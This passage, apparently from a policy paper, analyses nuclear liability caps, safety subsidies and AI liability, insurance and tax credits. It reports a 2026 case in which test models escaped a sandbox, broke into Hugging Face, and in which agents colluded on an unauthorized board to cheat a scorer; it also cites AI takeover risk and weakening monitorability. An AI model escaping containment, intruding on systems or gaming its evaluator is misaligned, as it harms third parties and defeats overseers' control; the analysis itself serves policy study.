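In the 1950s, electric utilities and reactor makers would not enter the nuclear business without a limit on what they might owe after an accident. Congress set that limit in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the law works now.

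Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more harm than that, the owners of all large US reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5 percent surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion, and the companies' liability ends there. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims but has not specified in law where the money would come from, so either taxpayers or victims could bear the rest.

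Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm. Insurance pays the first $0.5 billion, and the owners of 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion, paying $100 million for each reactor. If a company's only reactor is the one that failed, it pays 1 percent of the harm, the same as a company whose only reactor had no accident. In Sproul and Zilberman's pool, the company whose reactor failed would owe the full cost.

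The arrangement gives all the owners a reason to watch one another, since each could lose $100 million through another owner's carelessness. But liability to outsiders is a weak incentive for the company running the plant, much weaker than the prospect of losing its own reactor. Heyes, in the magazine *Regulation* (2002), agrees that an accident would be enormously expensive for the operator even with the cap, but notes that the operator would lose far less than the $100 billion of harm that the worst accidents could do. He concludes that government inspectors have to supply the pressure that liability does not.

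No U.S. accident has come close to the limit. The largest was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. A similar three-reactor accident in the United States would have a limit of $47.8 billion, because the owners would have to contribute once for each reactor involved.

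Two other parts of the act are closer to the theory's damage subsidies. Reactors smaller than 100 megawatts need at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government pays for harm above the required amount, up to $560 million. The government also covers all liability of contractors at its own nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion. It can fine those contractors for safety violations, and their employees can go to prison for deliberate ones. These penalties could replace some of the incentive that a damage subsidy removes, although fines on nonprofit contractors cannot exceed the management fee.

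### What the nuclear liability cap is worth

Economists usually define the subsidy as the extra premium an owner would pay for insurance without a limit. Their estimates differ enormously.

*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the liability cap was $560 million. The subsidy is the expected harm above the cap. To calculate it, Dubin and Rothwell took what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover, which gives some indication of the chance of small accidents, and the regulator's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They then drew a curve between the two to cover accidents of intermediate size. An expert witness in a Canadian court case quoted their figure for the later $7 billion cap as $22 million.

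In a comment on that paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) instead used government studies of accident risk and concluded that the subsidy was probably less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. For a plant whose electricity costs $500 million a year to produce, that would be under $5 million a year. In 1975 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, arrived at a still lower estimate of $317,000 to $403,000 in 2001 dollars, according to a fact sheet from NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

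| Estimate | Liability cap at the time | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office | $560 million | $0.3–0.4 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes's correction | $7 billion | $2–6 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | $10 billion | under about $5 million |

The estimates differ partly because they use different caps, and a higher cap leaves less harm for others to bear. But the two estimates for the $560 million cap still differ by a factor of at least 150. Nearly all of the subsidy's value comes from accidents that have never happened in the United States, so each estimate depends on how likely those accidents are assumed to be.

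Heyes later disowned the method behind both academic papers, including his own. It assumes that somebody at an insurance company knows the true odds of a disaster and has set premiums accordingly, and he says that no such person exists. He thought that the true subsidy could well be ten times his own estimate. (He also gives a range of 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, but this would be roughly $40 million to $2.4 billion a year for a large reactor, so he has probably confused the units.)

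Rothwell also changed his mind, though in another direction. He came to believe that the act had provided no direct subsidy, according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. Without the act, a nuclear company would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the harm exceeded its assets. The pool may therefore give victims more money than they would otherwise receive. Heyes answers a similar argument by saying that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed.

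They use different baselines. A nuclear operator receives a subsidy compared with a company that must insure all the harm it could do, but it may not compared with an ordinary company that can go bankrupt. Under the theory in the earlier sections, judging whether operators take enough care requires the first comparison, and judging whether repealing the act would make them take more requires the second.

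None of the estimates measures safety. Heyes found little or no hard evidence on whether the cap makes operators less careful. Such evidence would be hard to get, because every large US reactor has the same cap and serious accidents are rare.

It is also hard to say how many reactors exist because of the act. The Congressional Research Service calls the act's liability limits crucial to establishing the industry, and the industry still considers them necessary for any new reactor. Heyes objects that this need doesn't justify keeping them. Helping reactors is justified only if, like the chemical carrier, they are worth more to society than their owners can collect. Congress expected the young industry to need the act for only ten years. In 2024, Congress extended the act for new reactors to the end of 2065, and it has repeatedly extended the launch industry's protection too.

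### What a direct comparison would need

The fall in Ohio's injuries was about three times as large as the extra fall in Michigan's leaks, but this does not show that grants are three times as effective as ending a damage subsidy. The two figures measure different harms, and Michigan's compares the state with other states, while Ohio's compares volunteers with their own past.

The cases provide more evidence about moral hazard than about any other part of the theory. In both Michigan and Texas, firms became safer when they had to bear more of the cost of their accidents, at least where an insurer could tell how risky they were. Neither state tested a subsidy limited to the damages a firm could not have paid itself, which in theory should leave safety unchanged. Michigan's fund paid nearly the whole bill, including the part a station could have afforded.

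Serpa and Krishnan's main result concerns which firms stay in the market, and the evidence covers only half of it. Leak-prone stations and careless oil operators seem to have been more likely to leave when they lost their protection, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that a subsidy for prevention should mainly help firms that can become safe cheaply, but the evidence from Ohio's program is unclear. The program's staff believed that the applicants were unusually committed to safety, yet the applicants' past claims had cost about 4 percent more than was normal for their industries. The study did not follow employers that never applied or examine whether the grants kept anyone in business.

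A government could find out more at little cost. When a grant program has more good applicants than it can fund, it could choose among them by lottery and use the losers as a control group. A state that wanted to close its tank fund could spend the same money on grants for new tanks while a neighboring state kept its fund. Researchers could then compare leaks, closures and public spending under the two subsidies.

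Such experiments work when accidents are common. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana had thousands of leaks, so a change of one or two leaks per 100 sites was easy to detect. There are almost no reactor accidents to count, and the same will be true of AI harms that are both very rare and very large.

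## Who pays today for AI safety, and for the harm AI does to outsiders?

At the end of 2026, AI developers pay for their own safety work, apart from general tax breaks for research. In the United States, they usually have to compensate outsiders for harm only if someone can prove the developer was at fault. Researchers and advocates have proposed subsidizing developers' safety work, and some people in the industry have asked the government to promise to pay part of developers' damages, but Congress has passed neither measure. Insurers sell far less coverage than the largest developers could need, so victims might bear much of the loss after a serious accident.

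### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment connected to the outside only through another company's software. On July 9 the models found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's client alert. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

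METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, investigated how the models had behaved while working as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

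Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so the harm it suffered was third-party harm. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which passed a little of the work to thousands of other people.

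Liability works only if victims learn who harmed them. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it did not know whose models were responsible, and OpenAI came forward days later. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, two of which had noticed nothing. A developer that has to pay for every break-in it reports has a reason to search less carefully. In an interview (CBS News' *Transcript*, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for mandatory disclosure of attacks by agents. Michigan's tank owners had a similar reason to hide leaks, but they risked heavy fines if they did.

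### What California and other plaintiffs have to prove

California sued OpenAI on November 16 after the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". Its spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

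California brings two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has ruled on either, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A victim such as Hugging Face could try the other claims in the table.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to prove |
|---|---|
| Unfair competition | The company used unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, such as misleading statements about safety |
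| Public nuisance | Its conduct affects a community or a considerable number of people; California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value |
| Federal hacking law | Somebody intentionally entered a computer without permission and recklessly caused damage |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable precautions, and this caused the harm |
| Strict liability | The company's AI caused the harm, however careful the company was |

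The penalties California wants depend little on the size of the harm. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together. If it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack, they would owe $85 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be a much larger sum but would also not be based on the harm.

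The nuisance claim raises a difficulty for AI that it does not raise for railroads, because testing whether a model can hack is itself safety work. A developer needs to know what a model can do before releasing it. If developers have to pay for accidents during tests, they have a reason to build better sandboxes but also a reason to test less. The incentive to test less does little damage as long as developers would also have to pay for harm an untested model caused after release. If victims of released models find it harder to win in court than victims of test accidents, developers will test too little.

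Intent is the hard part of applying the federal hacking law here, because no person told the models to enter Hugging Face's computers and no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks in. Cohen and colleagues think a plaintiff could plausibly argue that OpenAI was reckless to reduce the safeguards on a model built to exploit software while leaving it any path to the internet. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program had copied itself across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defense. Such a record may reflect real care, but it costs much less than a secure sandbox.

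Most of this theory assumes strict liability, which is unlikely under current US law. Law professor Ryan Calo expects courts not to impose it on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Victims would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what precautions are reasonable. Law professor Anat Lior says courts can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a driverless car runs a red light. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computers could be a similar case.

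Other governments have brought further claims against OpenAI. Florida's suit over ChatGPT includes two product liability counts, which depend on whether a court treats the chatbot as a product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If that claim succeeds, a developer could owe damages to people whom a customer deliberately hurt.

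These obstacles weaken a developer's incentives even when it is rich. Suppose the law imposed strict liability, but only three victims in ten could identify the developer and prove their case. The developer would expect to pay 30 for an accident that does 100 of harm. If its costs were the same as the chemical carrier's, it would choose care of 0.06 instead of 0.2, as if it had only 30 in assets. A negligence rule can create better incentives, but only if courts know what the standard of care should be.

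A new EU product liability directive takes effect in December 2026. Axios expects it to make compensation easier to get for harm from defective commercial AI software. Claimants have to show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive. European regulators can also fine companies under the separate AI Act, such as for failing to label AI-generated content, but the fines do not compensate victims.

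### Bills that would widen or narrow liability

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, comes closest to the facts of the Hugging Face case. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to set reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Courts would judge the developer's care, as in any negligence case, instead of having to work out what an AI system intended.

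Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, goes further. Victims could sue developers under strict liability as well as negligence, and for financial or psychological harm as well as injury, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The 2025 AI LEAD Act, also a bill, would apply product liability to AI too. It prescribes no particular precautions. Its supporters justify this in a Senate Judiciary Committee summary with the economists' argument that developers that have to pay for harm will have a reason to find the right precautions.

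Senate negotiators have discussed a less direct approach, a legal duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block unsafe models, but the draft would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

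In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect AI developers from state penalties when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). The exact scope is unclear, but if Congress extended the protection to damages, a hospital that lost its records to a criminal with an AI model might have nobody to sue who could pay. The developer would gain as much as if the government had promised to pay those damages, but the hospital would bear the cost. The protection would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, since no outsider misused the models.

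A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years state laws on how developers build AI models. It would leave general consumer protection laws in place (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so California could probably still bring a suit like its current one. None of these proposals is law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will expire, and the Democrats will then take control of both chambers. Voters seem to want action on AI, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what form that will take.

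### What insurers cover

The largest developers carry ordinary liability and cyber insurance, but they cannot buy enough to cover the harm their models might do. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Insurers that specialize in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Those insurers have a product to sell, but Anthropic also warned investors before its first public share sale that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

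According to the broker Aon, more than 90 percent of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, but insurers have begun to exclude it. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Businesses buy these policies to cover injuries and property damage to others, so a company that uses an AI agent could be uninsured when the agent harms somebody. Specialized AI policies can fill the gap, but some exclude systems that the buyer cannot explain, which could rule out most advanced models.

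Cyber insurers have done the opposite and now often promise to cover attacks that involve AI. But a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), and some insurers exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once. An Aon executive said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's mistake. Cyber insurance also tends to pay the company that was attacked. If an insurer paid Hugging Face's costs, OpenAI would have no extra reason to take care unless the insurer then sued OpenAI.

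Compulsory insurance improves safety only when the insurer can see how careful its customer is. AI insurers often test a model in simulations to estimate how often it makes errors, which amounts to an outside audit. But they have few past losses to learn from, and a model can change a lot before the policy expires. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes use an internal safety report to deny executives cover for their personal liability. That would encourage executives to act on warnings, but also to discourage employees from writing them down.

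Some industry officials have called for a federal backstop, a promise that the government would pay claims beyond what insurance covers. None exists for AI. A backstop that paid everything above $50 million, where Munich Re's cover stops, would cover claims that the largest developers could afford, so they would take less care. Anthropic has sought a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A serious accident might wipe out much of that value, but what remained could still exceed the limit of any policy now on sale. To keep developers careful, a backstop would therefore have to start much higher, where the developer's own money ran out.

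### A tax credit for safety research

Companies already receive tax breaks for research, but these do little to favor safety because they also reward work that makes models more powerful. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a March 2025 memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for safety research by developers of the most advanced models.

The credit would cover eight fields, including alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values), security, fail-safe mechanisms, privacy and fairness. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on these fields than in the previous year, maintain a public plan for managing the risks of its models, and publish its findings, though it could redact them for security reasons. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would administer the credit, which would expire after ten years unless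 Congress renewed it.

Pollution research supports subsidizing discoveries that other firms can copy, and the publication rule fits that argument. But the credit would leave out many of the precautions that might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It would probably cover research on better sandboxes but not paying engineers to watch a test over a weekend.

How much developers would receive is less clear. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel imagines a developer called Matrix that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. He describes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as income on which Matrix would pay no tax. At the 21 percent federal corporate rate, that saves Matrix only $2.1 million. He also says the growth condition should reward new rather than existing spending, yet he applies the 25 percent to the whole $40 million. The table compares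 three versions, assuming Matrix spent $39 million the year before.

| Version of the incentive | Matrix saves | Share of its safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit on all qualifying spending | $10 million | 25% |
| $10 million of income free of tax | $2.1 million | 5.3% |
| 25% credit on the increase only | $0.25 million | 0.6% |

With a credit on all its spending, Matrix would gain $10 million by spending $1 million more than last year. Nearly all of the public money would pay for research Matrix was already doing, and a developer whose safety budget was already growing would not have to change anything. A credit on only the increase would waste less, but each extra dollar of spending would raise the next year's baseline, so the developer would then lose much of what it had gained.

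The rule for judgment-proof firms sets the subsidy rate equal to the share of harm the firm does not pay for, which gives a rough test of the credit's rate. A true 25 percent credit would suit a developer that expects to pay for three-quarters of the harm it does. If only three in ten victims could win their cases, the right rate would be 70 percent. Published research also benefits other developers, which would justify a higher rate in both cases.

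In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel make a broader argument for using the tax code. They write that for every dollar AI labs spend on safety, tens or even hundreds go into building more powerful systems, because the labs collect the rewards and leave the worst risks to everyone else. US politicians resist rules that might slow American companies in a race with China. A tax credit for safety research avoids that objection because it makes such research profitable without making other research unprofitable.

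Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also give customers an incentive to buy secure AI products, and so a reason to pay for safety that protects other people. Somebody would have to certify which products are secure. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. A developer that had collected large credits would have more to lose from being unsafe, much as it would under liability. Their 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, included escalating tax penalties for developers that did not comply. Taking back a tax benefit is milder than a penalty and has no effect on a developer that never claimed the benefit. Congress has enacted neither this framework nor the 25 percent credit.

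### Public grants and outside auditors

Governments also fund some safety research directly, but they spend much less than the developers' own budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, partly financed by companies and charities. The Great American AI Act would provide $300 million over three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already works with several developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That money would pay for overseeing developers rather than for their safety work.

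A government that pays a share of safety spending needs someone to check that spending. Under the same draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems. A developer that failed to comply could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

For now, developers have made only voluntary commitments. In September 2026, leaders of six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls that has no legal force (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). On December 3, the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor the safety of its models (CNA, *US administration officials met with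 signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They are also to announce by that date how they will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, and to have minimum standards for these controls in place by January 31, 2027.

These auditors will examine whether a company's controls work. A subsidy for a share of safety costs would require checking both that and what the company spent, because a tax inspector could confirm that a developer paid a researcher but could not easily tell whether her work was about safety. Each company will also hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. This was less of a problem with Ohio's safety grants, because the state insurer that paid for the equipment sent its own consultants and could compare each employer's reports with its injury claims.

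## Do the results hold for rare, catastrophic harm from AI?

The case for subsidizing safety is stronger when an AI accident could cause far more damage than its developer is worth, and there is then almost no case for helping the developer pay damages. But the safety subsidy would have to cover most of the developer's safety costs, and governments cannot yet distinguish those costs from its other spending. The subsidy would also do little to slow the race between developers, which may be a larger source of danger than a lack of safety work. Public money would still be useful after a disaster, mainly for helping the victims.

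### Harm ten times what a developer is worth

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. Its owners can lose only a tenth of that, so under the earlier rule for judgment-proof firms, the government should pay 90 percent of the developer's cost of care. A government that cannot observe care could instead reward the developer for every period without an accident, but each reward would have to be $9 trillion.

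The table uses invented figures to show what each policy would cost, in billions of dollars a year. If the developer takes no care, it has a 2 percent chance of an accident each year, and halving that chance costs $50 billion a year. As with the chemical carrier, the cost rises with the square of the reduction, so a reduction one-tenth as large costs one-hundredth as much.

| The government pays | Chance of accident | Cost of care | Expected harm | Public money |
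|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9% | 0.5 | 190 | 0 |
| 90% of care | 1% | 50 | 100 | 45 |
| $9 trillion for each year without an accident | 1% | 50 | 100 | 8,910 |
| Damages above $1 trillion | 1.9% | 0.5 | 190 | 171 |

With no subsidy, the developer spends a hundredth of what it should on care. The cost share corrects this for $45 billion a year. The reward produces the same care but costs about 200 times as much, because the government pays it in 99 years out of 100. For the carrier, whose accidents were smaller and more frequent, the reward cost only eight times as much as the cost share.

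As with the judgment-proof carrier, paying the damages the developer cannot pay prevents no accidents and attracts no firms, and here it costs the government an average of $171 billion a year. A damage subsidy saves the owners nothing until it covers more than 90 percent of the harm, and by then the government has spent $9 trillion. Serpa and Krishnan recommend adding a damage subsidy where competition matters more than reliability, but that recommendation does not work for harm on this scale.

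The right size of the safety subsidy is much harder to settle. If the worst accident would do $5 trillion of harm, the government should pay 80 percent of the cost of care, and if it would do $20 trillion, 95 percent. The difference matters because a developer that pays 5 percent of the cost takes four times as much care as one that pays 20 percent. The cost of raising public money matters for the same reason. If raising a dollar costs the economy an extra 30 cents, the best share falls only from 90 to about 87 percent, but the developer takes about a fifth less care.

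The company's $1 trillion market value also overstates what victims would receive. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that AI startups own mostly intangible assets, such as algorithms, and depend on employees who can leave. After a disaster, a court might find little to sell. The market value is still a reasonable guide to how careful the owners will be, because they would lose the profits they had expected. Insurance would add little to what victims receive. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one firm, or 0.2 percent of the harm in this example.

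### When nobody can be compensated

A damage subsidy needs victims who can sue, courts that can award damages and a government that can pay. All three might disappear if AI systems took control from people, and a promise to pay part of the damages would then be worth nothing to anyone, including the developer. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who until this year led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

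The rule for safety subsidies still gives an answer, but it implies that the government should pay almost the whole cost of care. A catastrophe would destroy the developer too, so its owners have some reason to prevent it even if no court would hold them liable. But if the harm were equivalent to $1,000 trillion, their $1 trillion stake would be a thousandth of it, and the government's share would be 99.9 percent. The government would then in effect be buying the safety work, and would want to choose which work is done.

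Liability for smaller accidents may still help prevent catastrophes. Trout expects precautions against survivable disasters to also reduce the risk of unsurvivable ones, to the extent that the two have related causes. If he is right, the damages a developer expects to pay for survivable accidents give it one of its few financial reasons to guard against the worst ones, and subsidizing those damages would weaken that reason.

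### Governments that cannot refuse to help

In Serpa and Krishnan's model, the government announces its subsidies in advance. Real governments also pay out money they never promised, as they did to banks in 2008. A developer that expects a bailout already has an ex post subsidy without paying a premium. Economists call the resulting carelessness "charity hazard".

The effect of a rescue on safety depends on who receives the help. If the owners of the $1 trillion developer expect a rescue to save half their stake, they will take half as much care, and the right cost share rises from 90 to 95 percent. Aid doesn't change the developer's care if it goes only to victims, for harm the developer could not have paid for. A rescue that keeps the company running but removes its owners, as Bernardo and colleagues recommend, also avoids the reduction in care.

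Trout says that for charity hazard to arise in AI, a disaster has to be large enough to force a government response, and the government has to see the industry as too important to lose. He thinks that nobody can yet rule out disasters of that size, and that US administrations of both parties increasingly regard AI as critical to the economy and national security. The government could also help in less obvious ways than a bailout, such as cheap loans or generous contracts.

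On the other hand, a disaster could turn the government against the industry. Public anger after the Three Mile Island and Fukushima accidents led to stricter regulation and slower growth for nuclear power, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. The more a developer expects such a response, the less it can count on a rescue. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible seem to have received little charity, though they relied on the government's emergency services.

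A government could charge developers for the protection it expects to provide. Trout has proposed that it sell them insurance against disasters that no private insurer would cover, at premiums that reflect each developer's risk. In the example, a developer that had halved its risk would pay $90 billion a year, and each further cut of a tenth of a percentage point would save it $9 billion. These premiums would give the developer as much reason to take care as the 90 percent subsidy does, and would bring the government money. But few developers could afford them, and governments have a poor record of pricing risk. The US flood insurance program has struggled to price it, and the nuclear and terrorism programs charge essentially flat rates.

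A government would also struggle to commit to paying the $9 trillion reward. After a year without a catastrophe, it would have a strong reason to refuse to pay more than its annual tax revenue, and the developer would know this in advance. A cost share is more credible because the government pays as the bills arrive.

### Relief when everyone loses at once

Economists have another argument for public money after a disaster, and it does not depend on how firms behave. Shavell (2014), in *A general rationale for a governmental role*, imagines people who can share risks with one another perfectly. Suppose 100 households each own a $200,000 house. If ten houses burn down, each household bears $20,000 of the loss. If every house burns down, each household bears the full $200,000, because sharing cannot reduce a loss that all of them suffer equally.

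The government, however, has already collected taxes to pay for parks, roads and other public goods. After a large enough disaster, people would rather have some of that money back. Let *y* be each person's wealth and *t* the tax each person pays. If *m* out of *n* people suffer a loss of *h*, relief makes everyone better off when

*u*′(*y* − *t* − (*m*/*n*)*h*) > *n* × *v*′(*nt*).

The left side is what one more dollar is worth to a person after everyone has shared the loss. The right side is the value of one more dollar of public goods, multiplied by *n* because everybody enjoys them. As *m* rises, people get poorer, so the left side grows.

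Shavell also finds that subsidizing the contracts by which people share risk, like flood insurance, can improve on having no relief if the subsidy is ex post, but not if it is ex ante. The ex ante subsidy pays people when they sign, before anyone knows how many will suffer a loss, so it takes the same amount from public goods in good years and bad. The ex post subsidy adds to the payouts, so it takes money from public goods only when a disaster happens. Nothing in his model can make an accident less likely, so the finding neither supports nor undercuts the case for subsidizing safety.

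Shavell's argument supports relief for the victims of a $10 trillion AI accident, who would be too numerous for insurers to help. It does not justify reducing the developer's liability, and the developer could still owe everything it had. He sets aside moral hazard, which he says relief generally makes worse. He also sets aside harms that money does not ease, since people would not buy insurance against them. His argument would therefore be weaker for a disaster in which most of the harm was loss of life.

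### What counts as safety spending

The subsidy that best suits catastrophic harm covers a large share of safety costs, but a larger share also makes it more profitable to mislabel other expenses as safety work, already a problem with the carriers. At 90 percent, a developer that passes off $1 billion of ordinary research as safety work collects $900 million.

Often the developer would not need to lie. Chatbots sometimes invent facts, which can hurt people and puts off customers, so developers already spend heavily on the problem. Trout concludes that competition leads developers to fund a lot of safety work of this kind but to neglect work on disasters too rare to affect sales. A subsidy for everything with a safety benefit would therefore go largely to product improvements that developers would have made anyway.

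Other research makes models both safer and more powerful. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, worried that this could be true even of research on forecasting what future models will be able to do. The respondent thought advances in abilities that people can also misuse could offset the safety benefits.

Developers' own accounts are not much help. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety, but according to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the figure is based on one week of best-effort labels. The company manages its chips as a single pool and does not plan their use by workload, so an auditor checking a claim for a 90 percent subsidy would have to create records that the developer never kept.

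Gan's model suggests that an auditor should focus on whether safety work also makes AI models more powerful. Gan considers 13 ways safety research might work and calculates how much a regulator adds to the risk of catastrophe by fixing the split of computing power before learning which is true. In the main comparison, the added risk is at most 0.15 percentage points if safety work does not advance capabilities, and up to 5.9 points if it does. Finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce that 5.9-point maximum.

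The model does not include subsidies, but it suggests two further problems with them. First, safety research needs chips that would otherwise serve customers or train stronger models. Taking them from training also slows development, but a developer given a cash subsidy could choose where to take them from, and it has a commercial reason to protect training. Second, safety knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows, so Gan finds that extra safety work should come early. The proposed US tax credit might instead encourage a developer to start small, because the credit would be available only if safety spending grew from the year before.

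If the government could measure how safe a model was, it could pay for the result and ignore the labels. But measuring safety is becoming more difficult. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties are weakening faster than the institute expected. A model may therefore pass a safety test because it is safe or because the monitor missed what it did.

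This makes both kinds of subsidy less effective. A government that subsidizes safety learns less about what it is buying, and a court deciding who caused an accident may find less evidence of what the AI system did and why.

### Too few accidents to learn from

A government could learn from a long accident record which of the two chemical carriers was safer. Suppose it initially thinks a carrier is equally likely to have a 20 percent or a 30 percent chance of an accident each year. If the carrier then goes ten years without an accident, the probability that it is the safer one rises from 50 to 79 percent. If an AI developer's yearly chance of an accident is either 1 or 2 percent, ten years without one raise that probability from 50 to only 53 percent.

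The government therefore cannot wait to see which developer is safe and then support it. A subsidy that safer firms value more, such as a cost share for care, becomes more attractive as a result. But that method assumes that each firm knows its own ability to become safe. A carrier learns this from decades of spills, while a developer building a new kind of system has little evidence about it.

Developers may also be overconfident, which Trout expects to be common in a young industry full of startups. Trout adds that even if developers have the best intentions, when several of them each judge whether a powerful system is safe to release, the one that makes the most optimistic mistake will release it. Such a mistake becomes more likely as the number of developers grows.

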